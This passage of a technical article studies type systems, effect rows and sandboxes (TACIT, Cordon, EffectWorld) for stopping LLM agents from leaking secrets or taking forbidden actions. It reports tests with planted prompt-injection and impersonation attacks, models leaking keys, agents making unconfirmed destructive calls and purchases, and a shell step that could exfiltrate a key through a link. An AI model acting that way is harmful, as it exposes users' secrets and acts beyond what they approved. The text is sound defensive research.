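- `String -> String` may use no capabilities, so it has no side effects.

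Like a row, the list in braces is an upper bound, and the second type's list is empty. *What's in the Box* (Xu, Bračevac and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory behind the current version of these types and proves it sound with the Lean proof assistant.

The user marks some directories as classified. When the agent's program reads a file there, it gets the contents wrapped in a type called `Classified`. The program can't unwrap them. It can only call `map`, which applies a function to the hidden contents and wraps the result again, and `map` accepts only functions with an empty bound. With the tool names from the example, plan D becomes:

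```
key = readClassified("private/key")
page = key.map(k => fetch_page(site + k))
```

The function in the second line uses the network, so its type is `String ->{net} String`. Since `map` requires `String -> String`, the compiler rejects the program. The agent could try adding the wrapped key to the address without `map`, but converting a classified value to text produces only the word "Classified" and some asterisks.

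Plan A needs small changes but still works:

```
page = fetch_page(advisories)
code = readClassified("billing")
report = code.map(c => compare(page, c))
writeClassified("report", report)
```

Here `compare` only calculates, so its bound is empty. The report is also classified, and the program saves it in a classified directory.

Some work on secret text needs a language model. TACIT assumes that the model running the agent is in the cloud and may be hostile, so it provides a second, trusted model on the user's own system. The agent's program can send this trusted model a classified document and get back a classified summary. If the program prints the summary, the user sees the text on a separate channel and the cloud model receives only asterisks. Because the secret never enters the cloud model's conversation, it can't raise the label of everything that follows there.

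### Why an empty bound on a small piece of code works

A bound on the whole plan has to allow reading files and using the network, because plan A legitimately does both. But a leak requires a piece of code that can both read the secret and send it. In TACIT, the only untrusted code that can read the secret is a function passed to `map`, and that function can't send anything. The rest of the program can use the network but has only the wrapped value.

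A sandbox around the whole program has the same weakness as a row for the whole plan. Odersky and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a private file and then calls a cloud model. The sandbox permits both operations, and the data leaks by moving from one to the other inside it.

This approach also avoids much of the problem with long pipelines. A 100-step plan may have a row that contains every label, but each function passed to `map` can stay short and has its own bound, and steps elsewhere in the plan add nothing to that bound.

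The bounds inside `map` must be precise, because a single spurious capability causes a rejection. In Koka, functions stored in lists were one source of spurious effects. Xu and colleagues instead give an empty bound to a list of functions that read from the console, and the console capability appears only when code takes a function out to use it. A function that only checks whether the list is empty therefore has no effects and could go inside `map`.

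The check can still raise false alarms. A function that prints "halfway done" while it processes a secret would fail, even though the message reveals nothing. The agent can usually fix this by moving the print statement outside `map`.

The guarantee also depends on blocking some less obvious ways around it. Scala normally lets programmers override types or inspect objects while a program runs, and either feature could hide a capability. TACIT compiles agents' code in a "safe mode" that forbids both. A program can access files only within a block of code and can't save that access for later. Exceptions could carry a secret out in an error message, so the runtime catches them and turns them into ordinary values, which it can wrap as classified.

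### How Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT

The main safety test used a software project with a directory of secrets, including API keys and classified documents. Some of the 12 ordinary user tasks involved the secrets legitimately, such as summarising a classified incident report. The researchers paired each task with 10 planted attacks, for 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user asked for the secrets directly or pretended to be someone entitled to them. Two models each ran all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them as plain text.

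| Model | Secrets | Trials without a leak | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | wrapped | 100% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | plain text | 98.5% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | wrapped | 100% | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | plain text | 91.6% | 88.3% |

Claude leaked twice, both times after requests from someone posing as an authority. MiniMax leaked in three of the 120 trials with planted attacks and in eight of the other 11 trials. Safety therefore depended heavily on the model and on who was attacking when there was no wrapper. Neither model leaked anything with the wrapper, and the type system gives a reason to expect the same from other models.

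The wrapper did not reduce the number of completed tasks in this test. But Claude's large improvement shouldn't count as a benefit of the types. Odersky and colleagues say it may come from their setup, because in plain-text mode Claude often ran out of time or turns, or stopped to warn the user about an attack.

They also compared how well agents performed when writing typed programs and when making ordinary tool calls. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models each did slightly better with typed programs, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. At most 7.9 percent of the programs needed correction after a compiler error. On the software engineering benchmark, the typed version did slightly worse. The airline and shop tools return ordinary data, so the τ²-bench scores reflect the effect of using Scala, not of keeping data classified.

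The AgentDojo results are more informative about that drawback because many AgentDojo tools return classified data. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed, alongside CaMeL's published results for the same models.

| AgentDojo domain | Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | o4-mini-high, CaMeL | o4-mini-high, TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
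| workspace | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

TACIT completed fewer tasks than CaMeL in six of the eight comparisons, and by more than 20 points in two of them, though Odersky and colleagues call the two systems comparable. TACIT did far better on travel with Gemini, where CaMeL almost always failed. The table has no scores for an undefended agent, so it doesn't show how much either system reduced task completion.

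Both systems blocked all 963 attacks with Gemini and all but one with o4-mini-high. In the one attack counted against TACIT, the attacker had planted a recommendation for another hotel in some reviews. The agent booked the hotel the user had asked for but quoted the reviews, and the benchmark counted the quotation as a successful attack. TACIT's policy allowed the user to see public reviews, so this was not a leak.

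### What the types leave open

TACIT doesn't check whether the agent's work is correct, so an agent can summarise the wrong contract without breaking any rule. It also doesn't cover signals such as timing. A function inside `map` could run longer when the secret starts with "a", and an observer could learn one bit from the delay. External commands are also outside the type system, as with the shell.

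The guarantee also requires trusting that the compiler and library are correct and that the second model does not retain what it reads. Library code that bypasses safe mode needs a separate check. Xu and colleagues' proof covers the basic type system, but Odersky and colleagues say a further proof would be needed to show that safe mode provides all the guarantees claimed for it.

Someone also has to mark the right files as classified. If `private/key` is in an unmarked directory, the program reads its contents as ordinary text and plan D compiles. This mistake resembles declaring a false row for a tool, and neither the type system nor a more precise row can detect it.

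Finally, the classified label still spreads to anything a program computes from a classified file, even a single number, and stays there until someone with permission reveals the result. TACIT labels only those results, not the agent's whole conversation, so later steps that don't use them can still reach the network. But an agent that has to read a secret to decide what to do next sees only asterisks, which may be one reason TACIT completed fewer AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL in most comparisons.

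## When a row separates safe plans from dangerous ones

The check of the row was right about plans A and B when the policy was the original ban on sending mail and deleting files. If the policy instead forbids leaking repository contents, any check of the row is wrong about either plan A or plan D. Whether a row can enforce a policy depends on how the labels group the operations, and a short proof gives the exact condition for simple plans.

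### Labels that fit the policy

Suppose a policy forbids some operations and permits all others. Each tool performs one operation, and its declared row contains only that operation's label. A plan is a sequence of tool calls, all of which run. A label is mixed if it covers both a forbidden operation and a permitted one. Then some check of a plan's row gives the right verdict on every plan if and only if no label is mixed.

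The proof has two parts:

1. Suppose no label is mixed, and let the check reject any plan whose row contains the label of a forbidden operation. If a plan performs a forbidden operation, that operation's label is in the row, so the check rejects the plan. If the check rejects a plan, one of its steps has a label that covers a forbidden operation. Since the label isn't mixed, everything it covers is forbidden, so the rejection is correct.
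2. Suppose a label m covers a forbidden operation f and a permitted operation g. A plan that performs only f and a plan that performs only g both have the row ⟨m⟩. Any check of the row gives them the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them.

The assumptions matter because an omitted label could let a dangerous plan pass, while an extra label or a step that never runs could cause a safe plan to be flagged.

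To see what a mixed label does, suppose the catalogue gave downloading a page and sending mail the single label net and left the other three labels alone. A check without misses would have to reject every row containing net, so plan A would become a false alarm. But most rows would still settle the question:

| Labels in the row | Number of rows | Plans with this row |
|---|---|---|
| file.delete, with or without others | 8 | all dangerous |
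| neither file.delete nor net | 4 | all safe |
| net but not file.delete | 4 | some safe, some dangerous |

A check could therefore give three answers, and ask a person only about plans in the last group.

A single policy needs only two labels, one for what it permits and one for what it forbids. For the example policy, reading the repository and writing reports could share one label, and sending mail and deleting files could share the other. For k policies, 2ᵏ labels are always enough, because actions forbidden by exactly the same policies can share a label. Three policies therefore need at most eight labels, even for a catalogue of a thousand tools.

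### Histories that look the same

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the second part of the proof. It treats an agent's run as a history of events, such as tool calls, results and approvals. Any safeguard has access to only part of this history, called a projection. If a valid history and a violating one have the same projection, the safeguard can't reliably decide whether to allow the effect.

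A row is a projection that leaves out order, arguments and results. The table shows what three projections reveal about plan A, plan A with its first two lines swapped, and plan D.

| Projection | A | A, lines swapped | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| row | repo.read, web.get, report.write | the same | the same |
| order of operations | download, read, write | read, download, write | read, download, write |
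| source of the web address | fixed text | fixed text | fixed text and private key |

Only the last projection separates plan D from both versions of plan A.

The argument about projections proves that some mistake is unavoidable, but it doesn't establish which kind or how often it will happen. A safeguard can avoid misses by rejecting both histories, but it will then also block useful plans that look like violations. Only data about real plans can show how many of those there are.

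Chen and colleagues built a system, also called Cordon, that uses a larger projection. In their example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a Slack message. Each call is reasonable by itself, but the message may reveal the key. Cordon records that the message came from the summary and the summary from the log. It keeps outgoing messages in a queue and file changes in a separate copy until it has checked these links.

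Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows with risky effects. They compared it with safeguards modelled on existing kinds of defence, none of which was an effect row. Those safeguards stopped 14 of the effects in time, detected 5 too late and missed 26, whereas Chen and colleagues report that Cordon stopped all 45. They built the workflows around the risks that Cordon is designed to catch, so the gap is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use.

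A row also omits how many times an effect occurs, so a row with the label file.delete is the same for one deletion and for a thousand. In one workflow, a cleanup command deleted files only inside a permitted folder, but it deleted more of them than the policy allowed.

### Conditions to test on a pipeline

Real pipelines have helper functions, shells and more complicated policies. If the declarations are exact and every step can run, a row check is still reliable under the four conditions below.

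| Condition | How to test it | Example that fails | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels fit the policy. | List the operations under each label and look for mixed ones. | Koka's `net` covers both downloads and mail. | false alarm, or a miss if the policy allows `net` |
| Shared types don't merge tools. | Copy the helpers' code into the plan and see whether the row shrinks. | `audit(read_repo)` has mail.send in its row. | false alarm |
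| General-purpose steps are absent or confined to permitted effects. | Look for tools with a full row. | Plan C calls `shell("date")`. | false alarm |
| The policy concerns only which effects occur. | Change the order or arguments of an acceptable plan and see whether it is still acceptable. | Plan D puts a key in a web address, and an ETAS flow can write before it requests approval. | miss |

If copying the helpers' code into the plan shrinks the row, the check can safely use the shorter row. Even if the row doesn't shrink, it may still include tools the plan never calls, because the types may have merged some tools. This can happen when a plan calls the first function in a list, since all the functions in the list share one type.

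The first condition can fail even when the labels and the policy use the same words. Kovalenko and Redchych counted the destructive calls that models made without a request from the user, using several definitions of "destructive". Claude Haiku 5.5 made 70 such calls under one annotator's definition and 201 under the broader final one. The choice of definition barely affected the ranking of the models, but it matters much more for a policy check, which must decide whether to allow each call. Policy writers should therefore check which operations a label such as "destructive" covers before relying on it.

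The last condition excludes many useful policies, but a row can still show that some plans satisfy them. For example, if a policy requires approval before every deletion, a plan without file.delete in its row satisfies it regardless of the order of the plan's steps. Only the other plans need a request summary or a run-time monitor.

### Two broad rows for browser and server code

Koka's closed rows for web programs, ⟨dom, div⟩ for browser code and io for server code, are broad, but they are precise enough to keep each part from calling functions that only the other can run. Writing both parts as one program lets them share message types and functions, such as a date parser.

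Leijen describes a function called `tiersplit`, which takes the server part and the client (browser) part as arguments, connects them, and gives each a function for sending messages to the other. Under a policy that client code must be able to run in a browser, the label `dom` isn't mixed, because every operation it covers can run there. It would be mixed under a policy about damage, since it covers both changing one word on a page and erasing the whole page.

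Leijen's client row has no exn label, so the type checker rejects browser code that may throw an exception without catching it. A browser could run that code, so the rejection is a false alarm under a policy that concerns only where code can run. Adding exn to the row would remove the false alarm.

The types also prevent the two parts from sharing a variable. The compiler can remove the effects of each part's private variables, but if one part uses a variable defined outside both, the variable's state effect stays in the row and the program doesn't compile. Without this rule, the code might pass every check on its separate effects but stop working once the two parts run on different machines.

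### Four effect classes in EffectWorld

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, use only four labels. Their simulated environment, EffectWorld, gives each tool one of these effects and a matching rule:

| Effect | Meaning | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| pure | calculates from its arguments | find the date of "next Friday" | don't call it if the answer is already known |
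| read | reads data without changing it | list e-mails | don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| write | makes a change that someone can correct later | move a calendar event | read the current data first |
| destructive | deletes data, reaches other people or moves money | send an e-mail | propose it and wait for confirmation |

Unlike the Model Context Protocol's hints, this scheme counts sending mail as destructive. In the repository example, `send_mail` and `delete_file` would both be destructive, and the other narrow tools would be reads or writes. Plan A would have the row ⟨read, write⟩ and plan B the row ⟨read, destructive⟩. A ban on destructive effects would therefore correctly allow plan A and reject plan B, which is impossible with the ten more specific labels in Koka's io.

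EffectWorld's safety rules need more than a row, however. The confirmation rule depends on the order of events. The rule against duplicate actions depends on arguments and on a flag that records whether repeating a call changes anything further. The rule about reading before writing depends on a list of the resources each tool uses. EffectWorld checks all three by replaying an agent's past calls rather than inferring a row for a plan. The declarations let it do this without a human or a language model as judge.

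Kovalenko and Redchych trained small language models on examples that follow the rules. Before training, Qwen3-4B made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 office tasks. After training, it made none, and its success rate rose from 53 to 99 percent.

The next test used an online shop with 17 tools absent from the training data. The model's success rate on 547 tasks rose from 74 to 79 percent, but its unconfirmed destructive calls also rose, from 7 to 37. A version trained on cleaner data reached 83 percent with 24 such calls. In tasks that involved buying an item, the trained versions paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 cases.

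Showing the model each tool's effect, and varying the tools' names during training, reduced unconfirmed calls from 24 to 19, which was not a significant difference. Training also increased such calls in three other small models, from 1 or 2 each to between 6 and 45. Before training, those models had completed at most 14 percent of the shopping tasks, so their low starting counts may partly reflect how little they did.

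The effect classes transferred better than the models' habits. The existing rules detected unconfirmed purchases in the shop, with none added for its tools. A host could have blocked those purchases by checking the declared effect before each call and recording what the user had confirmed.

### One bound for the plan or one for each stage

A single shell call fills the row for a whole plan, so a programmer can instead divide the plan into stages and declare a closed row for each. The compiler infers each stage's row separately and rejects the program if a stage has a label outside its declaration.

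In ETAS, every tool, agent and flow has its own row. Tan and colleagues use these rows when people or automated tools revise an agent's code, because the compiler can check each new version against the same declarations. If a revision adds `send_mail` to a stage that should only read, the compiler can identify which stage violated its declaration.

The ten-stage plan below checks a billing system. Suppose the reports folder is inside the repository, so later stages can read what earlier ones saved there.

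| Stage | Call | Row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `fetch_page(advisories)` | web.get |
| 2 | `fetch_page(changelog)` | web.get |
| 3 | `read_repo("billing")` | repo.read |
| 4 | `read_repo("tests")` | repo.read |
| 5 | `write_report("draft")` | report.write |
| 6 | `shell("run_tests")` | all five labels |
| 7 | `read_repo("reports/results")` | repo.read |
| 8 | `fetch_page(link)`, with a link from the results | web.get |
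| 9 | `read_repo("owners")` | repo.read |
| 10 | `write_report("final")` | report.write |

The row for the whole plan has all five labels, but the separate rows for its ten stages are much more informative. They allow 14 of the 50 combinations of stage and label. For instance, they show that only stage 6 can send mail or delete a file directly.

The policy still forbids stage 6, so dividing the plan into stages doesn't make it acceptable. But a person now has to review only one command. Or a sandbox can confine that command, as it could in plan C, and then the row for the whole plan would be acceptable too.

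Keeping a separate row for each stage also loses less precision as plans grow. If a share p of steps is general-purpose, the expected share of stages with an informative row is 1 − p, whatever the plan's length. The chance that a whole plan of n steps has an informative row is only (1 − p)ⁿ if the steps are independent. If p is 46 percent, the rate of shell calls in open-source coding sessions, 54 percent of stages would keep an informative row, but only 0.2 percent of ten-step plans would.

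Ordinary software provides some evidence that smaller bounds help. Programs for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, often use dozens of packages from the npm collection. Each package normally has all the program's privileges. In *Containing Malicious Package Updates in npm with a Lightweight Permission System*, Ferreira, Jia and colleagues (2021) instead gave each package its own permissions for the network, files and other processes.

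In replays of three real attacks that added malicious code to a package update, the system blocked the code every time because none of the packages had needed any permissions before the attack. A sandbox around a whole program that needs files and the network would have had to allow access to both. The checks slowed 20 test applications by an average of 0.2 percent.

Other agent systems use bounds that carry more information than a row. *Soteria* (2026) describes a checker whose only information about each sub-plan is a contract specifying what must be true before and after the sub-plan runs. Unlike a row, a contract can restrict a call's arguments. In *LACUNA* (2026), the compiler checks each agent action before any of it runs, so a rejected action can't leave a task half finished.

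### What the shell stage can do to the other nine

Separate rows show what each stage may do, but stages that share files can still affect each other. In the ten-stage plan, the shell command in stage 6 can interfere with earlier and later work:

- It can delete or replace the draft that stage 5 saved.
- It can choose the test results that stage 7 reads.
- It can put a private key into the link in those results, which stage 8 then sends to an outside website.
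- It can delete the file that stage 9 needs.
- It can insert false information that stage 10 copies into the final report.

The leak through stage 8 works even if the shell has no network access. Both stages stay within their rows, but together they do the same thing as plan D.

The rows still limit the damage later stages can do. For example, a false test result can't make `read_repo` send mail. But this is true only if the shell can't change the tools or the rest of the plan's code, and can't leave a process running after stage 6 finishes. Such a process could send mail while stage 9 reads a file.

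Koka avoids a similar problem by rejecting browser and server code that shares a variable. A tool pipeline can't ban all sharing, because later steps need earlier results, but it can control what passes between stages. The shell could work on its own copy of the repository and pass only the test results to the next stage. This would protect the draft and the owners file, although the results could still contain a harmful link. To guard against that, the system would need to track where the data came from or restrict the sites that stage 8 may visit.

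Cordon combines several of these measures. It runs commands on a copy of the working directory, blocks the network by default and applies file changes only after checking them. In one test, a helper command that looked routine added data to a configuration file for remote logins. Cordon found the change in the copy and stopped it from reaching the real file. If Cordon can't capture a tool's changes, it either blocks the call or records that it can't undo the effects.

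### Evidence on precision and length

No study seems to have measured how the precision of an inferred row, or the false-alarm rate of a row check, changes as agent tool pipelines get longer, but several recent works cover related problems. *Agents as Software* (2026) mentions that more advanced workflow checks could examine effects. *AgentFlow* (2026) presents a tool that analyses agent programs without running them, and warns that the tool may report false positives because it includes every dependency the program's structure permits. A survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), reports that model checking, which searches a plan's possible states for violations, becomes intractable as plans grow. That result is about the amount of compute needed, and a row that takes little compute to infer could still be imprecise.

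Work by Adam and colleagues may be closer. According to *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), they summarise what tools do without running the tools, and check how agents use sandboxes. EffectWorld can't answer the question about pipeline length, because its best plans average only about two calls.

The nearest measurement comes from npm. In the design by Ferreira and colleagues, a package must have at least the permissions of every package it uses, so permissions accumulate in the same way as effect labels. The permission called "all" works like a full row. They inferred permissions for about 604,000 packages:

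| Permissions | Share of packages |
|---|---|
| none | 31.9% |
| some but not "all" | 9.4% |
| "all", because of the package's own code | 21.9% |
| "all", only because of other packages it uses | 36.8% |

More than 60% of the packages with full permissions had inherited them. This is strong evidence that combining code can make bounds much wider in practice. But the figures don't measure how quickly bounds widen as a package uses more dependencies, or how often the inherited permission is spurious, as it would be if the package used only a harmless function from a dependency whose other functions need "all".

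Ferreira and colleagues also checked 30 random packages by hand and found that 7 had received "all" unnecessarily. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 42 percent. The npm results also concern packages, which may contain many branches and unused functions, while an agent's script usually contains code for one task.

An experiment on agents would need a large set of real plans, grouped by length, and tools whose declarations someone has checked. Researchers could infer a row for each plan and run the plan many times with simulated tool results. The runs would establish some of the effects in E(p) but might miss those that only rare inputs trigger. People would then review each label that appeared in the row but not in any run to decide whether it was spurious.

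The main measure should be the false-alarm rate, the share of safe plans that the check rejects. The share of all plans rejected would be misleading, because longer plans are more likely to actually have a forbidden effect. Detecting a rise in the false-alarm rate from 10 to 20 percent would take about 200 safe plans in each length group, at a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. Long safe plans may be hard to find. In the earlier model with eight equally likely labels, only 6 percent of ten-step plans avoid two forbidden ones, so 200 safe plans would require about 3,500 plans in total. Testing policies that forbid rarer effects would reduce that number.

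The researchers should then repeat the inference on the same plans, making one change at a time. They could replace Koka's equations with subeffecting, divide a broad label, confine the shell or declare a row for each stage. This would show how much each problem contributes and whether longer plans make it worse.

The four conditions suggest that the false-alarm rate should stay near zero at every plan length for straight sequences of narrow tools with exact declarations and suitable labels. If 5 percent of the steps in safe plans are unrestricted shell commands, spread evenly, the rate should be about 40 percent for 10-step plans and 64 percent for 20-step plans. A much slower rise would suggest that shell commands are concentrated in a few plans, and that a row check could approve more long plans than the average rate of shell use implies.
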